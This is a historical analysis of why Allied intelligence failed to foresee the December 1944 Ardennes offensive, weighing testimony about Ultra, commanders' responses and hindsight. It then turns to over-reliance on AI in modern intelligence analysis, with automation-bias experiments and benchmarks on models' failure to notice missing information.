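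Some reports stopped much lower in the chain of command. Captain Joe Soya, who commanded a company of the 28th Division above the river Our, told Van Doren in 1982 that German patrols had kept probing his position and vanishing when his men tried to fight them, and that he heard tanks all night. On 13 December, the day before his company left the line, he reported this to his new battalion commander and asked him to pass it on. The commander asked whether he was getting nervous and said, "this is a quiet area". Soya was recalling an insult almost forty years later, so the exact words are uncertain, but the reply matches what headquarters were writing about the sector.

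Jay Von Werlhof, the traffic analyst whose lieutenant held back a map of German divisions, said his company did send First Army and SHAEF daily reports of growing activity, but not the map or the combined report, which put the separate bearings and identifications together. First Army's analysts would have had to reconstruct the picture themselves from the daily reports. Cizewski (2021), in *114th Signal Radio Intelligence Company*, confirms that Von Werlhof served in the unit but relies on Van Doren for the story, so the story still rests on one veteran's memory.

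Barth blames the reporting system as well as the people in it. Each report had to pass from battalion to regiment, division, corps and army. An officer could drop it at any step, and nobody was accountable for what disappeared. Officers at each level judged each report in isolation. A prisoner's rumour, a noisy night and a civilian's story were each easy to explain away, and whoever dismissed one had usually not seen the others.

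### Capabilities and intentions

According to Barth, a G-2 under American doctrine was supposed to estimate the enemy's capabilities (what he could do with his forces and supplies) and leave his intentions (what he would probably do) to the commander, while British intelligence officers forecast both.

Pogue thought the Ardennes had shown the danger of guessing at intentions. Bedell Smith told him that the intelligence chiefs had been "trying to outguess the Germans" when they should have worked from what the Germans could do. Analysts usually guessed by asking what a sensible Allied general would do in Germany's place. Such a general would not have committed his last reserves to a winter attack through forest, so they decided that the Germans would not either.

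American officers did not follow their own rule of estimating the enemy's capabilities rather than intentions. VIII Corps wrote that the Germans wanted its sector to stay quiet, and Dickson wrote that they would wait until the Americans had crossed the Roer. Both were guesses about German intentions, and each made a known capability seem less urgent.

Considering only German capabilities would not have solved everything, however. The Allies were also wrong about what the Germans could do, partly because they misjudged German fuel supplies. *The Winter Counteroffensives* points out that an officer who lists every possible German action can always claim afterwards to have predicted the one that happened, but a commander who tried to guard against the whole list would never attack. Someone therefore still has to judge which dangers are serious enough to commit troops against.

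Koch, Third Army's G-2, made a more useful estimate when he briefed Patton on 9 December. He counted four German divisions in the line opposite VIII Corps and five more in reserve, about two and a half times the strength facing Third Army. He compared these with the American divisions that could reach the area, three infantry and two armoured, and found that the Germans would still have a two-to-one advantage. Quinn praises him for going beyond capability to warn of what the Germans might intend, but most of his argument was about capability. He could show that an attack there would threaten Third Army's flank, and that a plan was worth having, without knowing that Hitler would attack.

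### What the commanders did with the warnings

Patton had worried about VIII Corps since at least 24 November, when he wrote in his diary that First Army was making "a terrible mistake" by leaving it static. After Koch's briefing he told his staff that they would be "in a position to meet whatever happens". He ordered outline plans for a move north but kept preparing his own offensive on the Saar. The planning took little effort and later helped him turn his army quickly, but it did not strengthen VIII Corps, which was outside his command. His headquarters later wrote that the Sixth Panzer Army would probably fight near Aachen, so Patton was preparing for a possibility rather than acting on a firm prediction.

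Strong's warning to Bradley is harder to date. Strong, Eisenhower's G-2, wrote to Pogue in 1951 that for at least two weeks before the attack he had been telling SHAEF's morning conference that the panzer reserve could go to Russia, counterattack an Allied breakthrough, or attack through the Ardennes. Bedell Smith sent him to warn Bradley in person, and Strong thought this was "about the first week in December". Van Doren dates the estimate behind the warning to 7 December and the visit to 14 December, and says Sibert defended the optimistic summary of 12 December at the meeting. If he did, the visit must have been later than Strong remembered. Neither date for the visit comes from a record made at the time.

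The date of Strong's visit matters because a warning in the first week of December would have given Bradley more than a week to act, while one on the 14th would have given him only two days. According to Van Doren, Bradley asked Eisenhower on 10 December for a newly arrived armoured division for the Ardennes, but Eisenhower sent it farther south. An early visit from Strong could explain the request, but so could the terrain expert's suggestion that same day.

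Accounts agree better on Bradley's answer. He told Strong that he knew of the danger and had chosen divisions to move into the Ardennes if the Germans attacked there. Bedell Smith remembered him saying, "let them come". Bradley later wrote that nobody had warned him of a counterattack in the Ardennes, which is hard to reconcile with what Strong and Smith remembered. He may have meant that nobody had told him it was likely. Strong had presented the Ardennes as one of three possibilities. Smith remembered Strong also naming the area east of the Vosges as a possible target whenever the Germans could expect six days of bad weather.

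Bradley wrote that only an "unequivocal indication" of an attack in the Ardennes could have made him stop the winter offensive. Hardly anything short of the German orders would have met that standard. But he could have taken smaller precautions without stopping the offensive, as General Raymond Barton of the 4th Division did at the southern end of VIII Corps. On 13 December Barton's G-2 told him about the build-up near Bitburg, then went to Bradley's headquarters in Luxembourg City to compare notes. The information he brought back worried Barton enough to recall men from rest areas behind the front, and on 15 December Barton met his regimental commanders to plan counterattacks.

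Eisenhower knew that the Germans might break through. He later said that he had discussed the risk with Bradley and decided to keep moving rather than build up a defensive line. SHAEF had been looking for a reserve corps since 20 November but had found only two airborne divisions, which were refitting at Reims. On 14 December Eisenhower was arranging extra troops for an attack on the Colmar pocket.

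Hodges and Dickson later disagreed about how First Army had responded to the warnings. Dickson said that Hodges read Estimate No. 37, asked Bradley for two more divisions and was refused. Hodges said that everyone, including Dickson, had expected the attack after the Roer crossing, and that Dickson would not have gone to Paris if he had thought an attack was coming. Dickson answered that he had given every warning he could and had not had any leave since Normandy. Whether or not Hodges asked for the divisions, he did not reinforce VIII Corps from his own army. On 13 December he took a combat command of the 9th Armored Division, about a third of the division, from Middleton's reserve and sent it north to support the attack on the Roer dams.

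## Whether reliance on Ultra caused the surprise

Omar Bradley, who commanded the army group that the Germans surprised, changed his explanation once he was free to mention Ultra. In his first memoir, *A Soldier's Story* (1951), he defended the thin Ardennes front as a calculated risk. In his second, *A General's Life* (1983), he wrote that intelligence officers had relied too much on Ultra, "to the exclusion of other intelligence sources", in a passage that Van Doren quotes. He argued that the German army had moved much of its traffic to land lines, and that nobody in intelligence seemed to have realised that the Germans could prepare an operation in complete radio and telephone silence.

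Pogue had made much the same charge in his 1980 talk, with more evidence. While he was preparing the official account in 1946 and 1947, an assistant read the intelligence reports of every headquarters, from special battalions up to SHAEF, from 1 September to the day of the attack, and worked out what the Allies had known week by week. Prisoners, patrols, aircraft and spies had together given a good picture of the build-up. Pogue thought the staffs had explained it away on the theory that "if an attack was imminent Ultra would have told us".

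Pogue could see from the reports what the staffs had known, but not why they had dismissed it, because ordinary intelligence reports could not mention Ultra. He got a hint in the early 1950s from Edwin Sibert, Bradley's G-2, who complained about a draft of Pogue's account. Sibert said that Pogue's security clearance was too low for him to hear the explanation, but that if he could hear it, he would not hold Sibert responsible, because some information had stopped arriving. Sibert was saying that he had lost a source, which differs from Bradley's later complaint, shared by Pogue, that the staffs had forgotten how to work without it.

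Sibert and Bradley both had reputations to protect. In 1978 Deutsch had already warned that Ultra could give commanders cover for controversial decisions. His example was General Mark Clark, who supported digging in instead of pushing inland after the January 1944 landing at Anzio, in Italy. Clark later said that decrypts about approaching German divisions had persuaded him. Deutsch answered that Allied planners had already allowed for those reinforcements. He added that the troops from outside Italy began to leave their trains only about a week after the landing, so the decrypts were a reason to hurry.

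Bradley's own view is harder to establish because he died in 1981 and his co-author, Clay Blair, finished *A General's Life*. The wording of the charge may be Blair's. The explanation is convenient, but it could still be correct, whoever wrote it.

The charge that reliance on Ultra caused the surprise combines claims that need different evidence. Allied staffs may have ignored other sources, or they may have read them but taken the lack of a warning in Ultra to mean that no attack was coming. They may instead have interpreted all the evidence, including Ultra, to fit a belief that Germany was too weak for a major offensive, in which case reliance on Ultra was not the main problem.

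### Whether the staffs ignored other sources

Van Doren replies that the staffs could not have relied on Ultra alone, because they needed other intelligence to make sense of the decrypts. Bradley's own memoir supports this point. In an earlier chapter, Bradley credited air reconnaissance and other sources, along with Ultra and Magic, for keeping him extraordinarily well informed.

After the war, the 12th Army Group's G-2 section sent out a questionnaire on the value of different kinds of intelligence. Howe reports that army staffs named prisoners, tactical air reconnaissance and photographs as their most constantly useful sources, followed by signals intelligence. Corps and division staffs also put prisoners first, but the section did not ask them about signals intelligence. These answers suggest that the staffs had not abandoned ordinary methods.

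But such statements may understate Ultra's contribution, since officers had to keep it secret. Lyman Kirkpatrick, an intelligence officer at Bradley's headquarters, wrote that 70 per cent of the best information came from aerial reconnaissance, the Resistance and prisoners. Prados (2019), in *Ultra and Overlord*, thinks Kirkpatrick was misleading historians, because Ultra had contributed so much in Normandy. The army staffs that answered the questionnaire may have been equally discreet.

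The December estimates are better evidence, because the staffs wrote them before the attack, when they had no failure to excuse. They discussed prisoners' morale, captured orders, troop arrivals and pilots' sightings. Pogue's complaint that staffs explained the evidence away also implies that they had read it. Pogue may be right that they analysed it less carefully than they would have without Ultra, but Bradley's phrase "to the exclusion of other intelligence sources" is wrong.

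Pogue probably also overstated how clear the intelligence had looked at the time. According to siginthistorian, Harry Hinsley found in the British official history that analysts at the commands had limited material from sources other than Ultra. Pogue's assistant had every unit's reports in one place and knew where the Germans had attacked. An analyst at 12th Army Group had neither advantage, and most of the front-line reports from the last three days never reached that headquarters.

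### The Peel Marshes report

Some writers share Bradley's view that the Allies could not imagine a hidden attack. According to RealClearHistory's *Bulge Was an Abysmal Allied Intel Failure* (2017), the high command thought the Germans could not secretly prepare such an operation in the Ardennes. Van Doren's best evidence against this is the annex that Bradley's own intelligence staff attached to their 17 November report, three weeks after the German attack out of the Peel Marshes.

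The 9th Panzer and 15th Panzer Grenadier Divisions had struck on a ten-mile front, across marshes cut up by canals and ditches, and caught the US 7th Armored Division by surprise. Sibert's staff concluded that the two divisions had gathered undetected, and warned that an enemy who did this could use the morning fog to attack with less than half an hour's notice. The staff recommended alert observation and listening posts, aggressive patrols, and defensive preparations for a variety of situations. They also wanted units to pass all information quickly to the next higher headquarters, because small reports, combined, could often reveal a hidden danger.

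Bradley had his own reason to remember the attack, because the fighting in the marshes tied down the 7th Armored Division, which the Allies needed for their November offensive. Van Doren, citing *A Soldier's Story*, says this helped delay the offensive. So both Bradley and his staff knew of a recent case in which German armour had attacked without warning from Ultra.

The annex shows that someone had thought of a silent attack, but not that anyone applied the lesson to the Ardennes. Two divisions in a marsh were a local problem, and an analyst could reasonably have believed that twenty would be impossible to hide. A month later, officers in the Ardennes were still dismissing the kind of small report that Sibert's staff had asked units to send up.

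The best evidence that staffs took a lack of warning from Ultra as a sign of safety is Rosengarten's remark that nobody heeded clues from other sources because Ultra had provided none. He made it in May 1945, long before Bradley's second memoir, and he had seen First Army's intelligence section at work. But his job may have led him to overrate Ultra's influence on Dickson, who distrusted information from outside his own headquarters.

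The Allies had also learned from experience that the absence of a report in Ultra could be good news. Deutsch points out that during their own deception operations, they inferred from the lack of German alarm in the decrypts that the deception was working. This inference was sound while the codebreakers were reading the relevant German traffic. By November they were rarely reading the German army's main key in the west, and the staffs may have kept reasoning this way without knowing how much had changed.

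Van Doren also objects that Ultra had not dried up, but this leaves open whether reliance on it caused the surprise, because most of the signals did not come from German army traffic. A steady flow of signals could even have made the lack of a warning more reassuring.

Not every headquarters was reassured by a lack of news. SHAEF admitted on 10 December that it had only vague rumours about the Sixth Panzer Army, and three days later it warned that an attack was likely unless the German divisions facing First Army soon dispersed. Howe, who reports this warning, says that SHAEF expected an attack intended to relieve the pressure on the German front. The lack of news probably reassured some staffs, but no surviving estimate gives it as a reason for confidence. Few people would have written this down, since most readers of the estimates were not allowed to know about Ultra.

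### What the decrypts justified

HistoryNet overstates how much warning Ultra gave. It calls the belief that Ultra gave no advance warning a "legend" and says that decrypts showed fuel and ammunition moving into the region behind the Ardennes, which would mean the Allies relied on Ultra too little or read it badly. But the Germans kept many of their stocks along the Rhine or east of it, where they looked like supplies for a defensive battle.

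Ralph Bennett, who had worked in Hut 3, made a more careful claim in *Ultra in the West*. He thought the decrypts gave "ample grounds for questioning the prevailing view" that the Germans would stay quiet until the next big Allied attack, and for reminding commanders of the danger of ignoring the possibility that they would act sooner. He did not say that the decrypts revealed the plan. Hinsley also thought the Allies should have done better, but he criticised them less sharply. He gave more weight to the decrypts that arrived days late and identified one important report that Bletchley Park never sent out.

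Tony Comer, the former GCHQ historian who writes as siginthistorian, objects that Bennett judged the commanders from Hut 3's signals alone. Bennett had not seen the other intelligence, either in 1944 or when he wrote his book in the late 1970s, and had never worked as an analyst combining different kinds of sources. Bennett recognised part of the problem. He said he was cautious about accusing others of a large mistake because Hut 3, which issued no forecasts, could not have made one. Comer criticises Hinsley less, but points out that neither Hinsley nor Bennett was a traffic analyst. Comer says he wants traffic analysis to receive more credit, so he has an interest in the argument too.

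Howe thought the evidence inconclusive because it indicated roughly when Hitler wanted to attack but not where. He and Bennett disagree less than they seem to, since the decrypts could be too weak to support a prediction but still strong enough to justify precautions. SHAEF came close to Bennett's position in its warning of 13 December, before the attack, but did not foresee the attack's scale.

The decrypts also look more telling in hindsight. Judging from Bennett's totals, Bletchley probably sent between 2,400 and 3,400 signals about the western front to Allied commands from 1 October to 15 December. The 29 entries on Van Doren's list are a small part of what the staffs had to read, even though some entries cover several signals. Most of the rest concerned airfields, supplies, repairs and movements elsewhere, and some of it would have supported other predictions.

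Roberta Wohlstetter described this problem in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). Before an attack, the useful signals are mixed with many irrelevant or misleading ones, which she called noise. Afterwards, people can pick out the useful signals because they know what to look for. Howe makes a similar point about the reviews of 1944 and 1945, whose writers could discard everything that had turned out not to matter.

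Hindsight also makes it easy to underestimate the risks of issuing a warning. On 12 November, First Army wrote that it believed the Germans would "stake all on an offensive in the west", and it wondered whether they could get ready before the American attack of 16 November. They were not ready by then, and a month passed without an offensive. Richard Betts, a political scientist who studied surprise attacks, argued that staffs who warn more readily also raise more false alarms, and that commanders then stop listening. First Army's November forecast was right about Hitler's intention, but by early December it could easily have looked like a false alarm.

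Hindsight also affected the commanders' memories. Marshall told Pogue in an interview that he believed Bradley was among those who had thought a German attack in the Ardennes desirable. He then said he thought this was hindsight, and that the commanders had simply been surprised and had not been very interested in German actions that October and November. Pogue described the conversation to Van Doren in two letters of 1985, so the account is secondhand, but it came from a man who had generally supported Bradley and Eisenhower.

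### Bradley's rivalry with Montgomery

Van Doren blames that lack of interest on Bradley's quarrel with Montgomery over who should lead the advance into Germany. After the November offensive fell short of the Rhine, Montgomery told Eisenhower that the plan had failed and pressed for changes in the command. At a conference in Maastricht on 7 December, Eisenhower gave Montgomery the main effort and an American army to support it. Bradley later wrote that "perhaps my professional future was at stake" at the meeting. Five days after the conference, his headquarters issued its confident summary of German weakness. Van Doren thinks the summary made a disappointing offensive look as successful as possible, and that Bradley was too absorbed in the dispute to see the danger.

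Some of the sources for this argument are weak. For Montgomery's letters to the head of the British Army and for a meeting in London on 12 December, Van Doren relies heavily on David Irving's *The War Between the Generals* (1981). In 2000 an English judge found that Irving had deliberately misrepresented historical evidence in his work on Hitler and the Holocaust, so details from him can't be trusted without checking the documents. But Bradley described the rivalry itself in his memoirs, and so did General James Gavin, who commanded an American airborne division.

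Van Doren also takes Oshima's messages from a popular history, Bruce Lee's *Marching Orders* (1995). Howe had already confirmed the main point from American records: Oshima reported several times that Hitler intended to attack, and SHAEF received that information. Howe says the attack was expected before the end of November, while Lee quotes Hitler as saying the beginning of November, but the difference does not affect the argument.

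Bradley's and Montgomery's staffs made the same mistake, which suggests that the rivalry between the two commanders did not cause it. If Bradley's staff had exaggerated German weakness to defend his strategy, Montgomery's staff should have been quick to point out German strength, since it would have helped his case. Instead, on the morning of the attack, Montgomery's headquarters published an assessment that the Germans could not mount a major offensive. The rivalry may still have taken up Bradley's attention and made his staff's language bolder.

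### The belief that Germany was too weak

Hugh Cole, quoted in Military History Visualized's *Why were the Allies surprised?*, summed up the common Allied view as "the enemy can still do something but he can't do much". The Allies believed Germany lacked the men, aircraft, tanks, fuel and ammunition. Military History Visualized argues that this belief, combined with the lack of information from Ultra, led staffs to misread the evidence. Comparing headquarters that used Ultra differently helps to separate the effects of the two.

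The staff of VIII Corps also thought that the Germans wanted the sector to stay quiet. They were not allowed to know about Ultra, so waiting for a decrypt cannot explain their view. Ultra may have influenced them through summaries from higher headquarters, but their theory that the Germans were rotating divisions through the sector also rested on their own observations of divisions arriving and leaving.

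First Army used Ultra less systematically than its neighbours, but it also expected the attack in the wrong place. The staff at 12th Army Group, who interpreted all other intelligence in light of the decrypts, were the most confident that Germany was wearing out. Relying heavily on Ultra may have made them more certain, but headquarters that relied on it less, or not at all, also failed to foresee the offensive.

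The Allies had also ignored Ultra when it conflicted with their plans. In September 1944 Montgomery was preparing to drop airborne troops at Arnhem, in the Netherlands, to seize a bridge over the Rhine. HistoryNet quotes a decrypt of 5 September showing that panzer divisions were moving to the Arnhem area to rest and refit. A second decrypt confirmed this the next day, and the Dutch underground soon reported SS panzer units nearby. The operation went ahead, and German armour helped defeat it. Staffs that trusted Ultra too much would have taken those decrypts more seriously. The belief that the German army was beaten explains the mistake better, and that belief persisted into December.

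Koch's briefing to Patton on 9 December shows that an officer with the same decrypts could reach a better conclusion. He noted that the German force opposite VIII Corps was three and a half divisions larger than the one facing the whole US Seventh Army, and only one division smaller than the one facing all of First Army. He treated that force as a threat even though the decrypts did not reveal a planned attack.

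Van Doren takes these figures from Koch's memoir, and Koch may have remembered his briefing as clearer than it was. Patton's order for outline plans supports the main point. But Koch's next written summary predicted only a spoiling attack, meant to disrupt the Allied offensive. According to the account on johnshaplin, many others, including Bradley, also thought the Germans might be planning one against Patton's offensive. Koch saw the danger to VIII Corps more clearly than most, but he still underestimated what the Germans would try.

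### The attack in Alsace

Two weeks after the Ardennes attack, on the night of 31 December, the Germans launched a smaller offensive in northern Alsace. Pogue says some Ultra information was available this time and that the Allies were better prepared. Decrypts also indicated that the Germans would bomb airfields in Belgium. According to Howe, the commander of the Ninth Tactical Air Command therefore sent up patrols at dawn and assigned combat pilots to help anti-aircraft crews recognise German aircraft. When the raid came on 1 January, the Germans found American fighters already in the air over two of the command's airfields. Elsewhere they destroyed many Allied aircraft on the ground.

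These cases are weak evidence for either Sibert or Pogue. The Allies did better when they had decrypts, which Sibert could have cited in his defence and Pogue as a sign of how dependent the Allies had become, but much else had changed. After the Ardennes, nobody still assumed that the Germans were incapable of attacking. German units were using their radios more, and other sources also pointed to the airfield raid. A different army group, the 6th, held the front in Alsace, so the comparison is between different staffs.

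A case from March 1945 shows how Ultra could correct overconfidence. After a run of victories, the 6th Army Group concluded that the German First and Seventh Armies were practically finished. Decrypts showed that both would fight again, and the Germans soon formed new defensive lines in the army group's path. In December 1944, the codebreakers had too little army traffic to correct a similar belief about the whole German front. That belief was the main cause of the surprise, and the shortage of decrypts made it easier to hold.

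## How people come to rely on AI in intelligence analysis

In 1944 officers at each headquarters decided which reports to pass up, and their commanders rarely learned what they had left out. Governments now give part of this sorting to AI pipelines, chains of software that collect, filter and interpret data. *AI and expertise*, an article in a CIA journal by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating "their senses and sense-making" to an agency. An agency that uses AI in turn delegates some of that work to software, so its own analysts may not know what the software left out.

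### What the systems take in and leave out

The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to find possible targets. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven before 2026 with about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave US commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). A single system is easier to search, but disagreements between separate systems can alert analysts to mistakes.

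Other agencies are moving the same way. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wants AI to help analysts sift its data. Its cybersecurity chief expects that tasks that now take days or weeks will go "much faster", according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*. Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that without change the intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they realize it.

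These systems differ, and much about them is secret, but information can drop out of any pipeline of this general kind at several stages:

| Stage | What enters | What can drop out | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Images, intercepted messages, agents' reports | Places no sensor covered, and units that stayed off the air | Nothing, unless someone marks the gap |
| Detection | Everything collected | Objects that the model scores below a set threshold | Marks on a map or image |
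| Ranking | Detections and reports that match a question | Whatever falls below the top of the list | The first page of results |
| Summary | The highest-ranked reports | Details that seem minor, including a report that contradicts the others | A few paragraphs |

Setting the detection threshold means trading missed vehicles against false detections. A low threshold catches more camouflaged vehicles but also flags more barns and shadows as vehicles. An operator who gets too many false detections has good reason to raise the threshold, and after that nobody sees the objects that scored just below it.

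Language models also leave things out when they write. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models' answers to medical questions and found that all six did more harm through omissions than through false statements. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, averaged 0.79 for harm by omission and 0.16 for harm by false statements. Caution about giving medical advice may explain some of the omissions, and it would matter less in an intelligence summary.

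Commanders can see every day how fast Maven works, but they would need a separate check to find out what it misses. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven's AI had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This lack of evidence does not prove that Maven made targeting worse, but speed alone is a poor reason to trust it.

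### Accepting a wrong answer

Psychologists distinguish two errors that people make when they rely too much on automation: following wrong advice (commission) and failing to act because the system raised no alarm (omission). The Ardennes surprise was closer to an error of omission, but most of the experimental evidence concerns commission.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, practised five times, and then identified ten more aircraft with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and the participant could change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human or an AI, whether it had finished its testing, and whether it was right.

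Participants who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching after AI advice. The chance was 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Moderate knowledge seems to have made people more willing to rely on the AI, though the differences are small.

In May 2025 Kahn and her co-authors ran the same experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the AI contradicted a cadet's first answer in 516 cases. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of these cases, or 3.9 per cent, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent of theirs. Both percentages are shares of all contradictions, including those where the AI was right. Counting only cases where the AI was wrong, and adjusting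 for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, cadets in 44.4 per cent of all cases and the public in 45.1 per cent. This gives some support to agencies that worry about too little trust in AI. The US geospatial intelligence agency, which analyses satellite images, named building its workforce's trust in AI as a priority, according to *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025* (Albon, 2025).

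Military training may explain why the cadets resisted wrong advice better, but the experiment cannot separate it from other differences. The cadets were also volunteers in their early twenties identifying aircraft, which is very different from senior analysts weighing conflicting reports. The effect of the adviser's reputation is more worrying for anyone relying on a trusted channel. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing", and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. The researchers had chosen right and wrong advice at random in both conditions, so the cadets were responding to a reputation that had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

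Experiments with language models also show that people use AI advice selectively. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered questions, read an AI's analysis and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent, but all but one of the models also led a significant number of people to abandon correct answers. Some did so because the analysis drew their attention to one striking detail, or made a bad outcome seem too serious to overlook.

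In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made 2,208 forecasts. On average they moved 41 per cent of the way from their own forecast toward a personal AI's, and 44 per cent toward a human expert's. Checking helped people in another experiment, *Confirmation bias* (2025). After seeing a model's answer and searching the web themselves, participants moved less toward that answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

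Participants in all these experiments gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which some researchers recommend to reduce over-reliance. This may be one reason people so often kept their first answers, but the results above cannot show it without a comparison with people who saw the AI's answer first. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites earlier work in which "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people think before accepting advice, reduced over-reliance. It also describes a study of 77 people who worked with a language model that the researchers had supplied with plausible falsehoods. The heaviest users tended to skip the initial reading and copy whole paragraphs.

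Making people answer first may also cause them to reject more good advice, since they then have a position to defend. It takes time too, because an analyst who needs two minutes for each report would spend nearly 17 hours reading 500 of them. Reading one in ten would take 100 minutes, which an agency could spare for important questions.

Analysts should choose those 50 reports at random or from a separate source. If they read only what the AI ranked highest, their estimate will miss whatever the AI missed. At Third Army, Koch kept his order-of-battle team away from Ultra for a similar reason. Even a separate estimate can be wrong in the same way, as VIII Corps's was in 1944.

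### Failing to act when no alarm comes

In December 1944, a source that intelligence officers trusted gave no clear warning, and they had no false decrypt to reject. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not measure this kind of error. When participants received no recommendation from the AI, they had no chance to reconsider, so there was no way to tell whether the lack of one had reassured them.

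Errors of omission may be harder to prevent, partly because a wrong answer at least gives an analyst something to check. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. They quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

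Users may also misjudge a system's accuracy by looking only at how many of its alarms are correct. If 95 out of 100 alarms are correct, users see a 95 per cent success rate. But if 190 real events took place, the system caught only half of them, and users will hear about the others late or not at all. In Normandy, commanders could confirm the Mortain warning within hours, but they had no comparable way to count the German movements that Ultra had missed.

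Researchers could test for this error by giving analysts a stream of raw reports with AI alerts and withholding the alert in some cases where the reports plainly pointed to an attack. They would tell only half of the analysts how much the AI had been able to observe. If the analysts who were told noticed more of the attacks, that would support reporting the AI's coverage along with every result.

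### Whether models notice what is missing

An AI model could help to prevent errors of omission if it noticed gaps in its own material. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this by giving 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, then asking which ones were missing. It scored the answers from 0 to 100, penalising both missed omissions and false reports of omissions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 71.2, but no model scored above 40 on changes to computer code.

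The same task was much easier when the researchers added material instead of removing it. The three models they tested this way scored at least 86 on insertions, and their scores were 56.9 per cent lower on average on omissions. Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate each piece of text to the others, because the model has nothing to attend to where a line is missing. When they put a marker at each gap, scores rose by 35.7 per cent on average.

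These results come from models that are well over a year old, and in June 2026 the project leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still listed no newer ones. A rerun of the test in *Croissant Tasks* (2026) scored 23 on code changes with one set-up and 45 with another, so the set-up affects the score a good deal. An AI agent that can run a file-comparison program should also find missing lines easily. But the program needs the complete original, and intelligence analysts never have a complete record of what an enemy is doing.

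Newer models have similar trouble with pictures. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed an essential part of an object from each of 452 images and asked nine models whether the part was visible. On average, the models correctly answered no 50.6 per cent of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.9 per cent, and the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 70.1 per cent. All nine failed on 73 of the images, so comparing their answers would not have exposed those mistakes.

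An agency might instead ask a second model to check the first one's summaries. Fox, Markham and colleagues tested this approach on notes of medical consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They made pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often a reviewing model scored the flawed note lower. Across eight designs, the reviewing models did so 79 to 94 per cent of the time when the error was something added or altered, but only 50 to 63 per cent when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Rewording the instructions and having reviewers vote did not solve the problem. Fox and colleagues cite another study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so human reviewers may have an advantage.

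Detection improved when the reviewing model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A version that checked each fact separately caught 24.6 per cent of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the sound ones. A version that did everything in a single request caught 36.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent, at roughly a tenth to a third of the cost.

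Applied to 1,000 summaries, of which 100 leave out something important, those rates would give the following results:

| Method | Omissions caught | Omissions missed | Sound summaries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check for each fact | 25 | 75 | 24 |
| Single request | 37 | 63 | 56 |

The method would still miss most omissions. The settings that worked on the test notes also did not work on real notes from commercial products, so an agency would have to tune the method on its own material. An intelligence office could make a similar checklist of the signs it expects before an attack, but the office would find only the signs that someone had thought to list.

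### Stating what the system covered

Bletchley's traffic analysts recommended notices about gaps in intelligence. An AI pipeline could attach a similar notice to each answer, listing the sources it searched, the period covered, and the sources that had no data.

Such a statement can make a large difference when a language model has to interpret a lack of evidence. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) asked three small models whether something was absent from a record. In one example, a model sees a list of conference papers, none of which has a certain phrase in its title. If the list is the conference's complete official index, the model can answer that no such paper exists. If the list shows only the top 20 search results, the right answer is "unknown". Without special instructions, the models wrongly answered "no" in 37 to 76 per cent of the cases where the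 evidence was incomplete.

Min and colleagues then explained the rule and told the models to reason step by step. The models got both the complete and the incomplete version right in at least 95 per cent of pairs when the text stated whether a list was complete, but in only 6 to 15 per cent when they had to infer this from the kind of source. Larger models may draw the inference better, but stating whether a list is complete takes little effort and makes the inference unnecessary.

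The evidence on human readers is more mixed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which statements of uncertainty helped people recognise unreliable advice and reduced over-reliance, but also notes conflicting results on whether explanations help. General warnings may do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a randomised trial with the phrase "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail" in its title. A note that cloud has blocked all images of a valley since Tuesday is more useful than a general warning, because the analyst then knows where to look. But readers might stop noticing such notes if every report carried a long list of gaps.

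The model itself is poorly suited to write such a statement. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), researchers withheld either the text or the image from ten models that normally use both. The models' outputs tended to describe the remaining source as enough. On one task, the models typically predicted that the missing source would change about 10 per cent of their answers, but it changed about 70 per cent. Withholding a whole source is an extreme case, and the researchers did not test partial damage.

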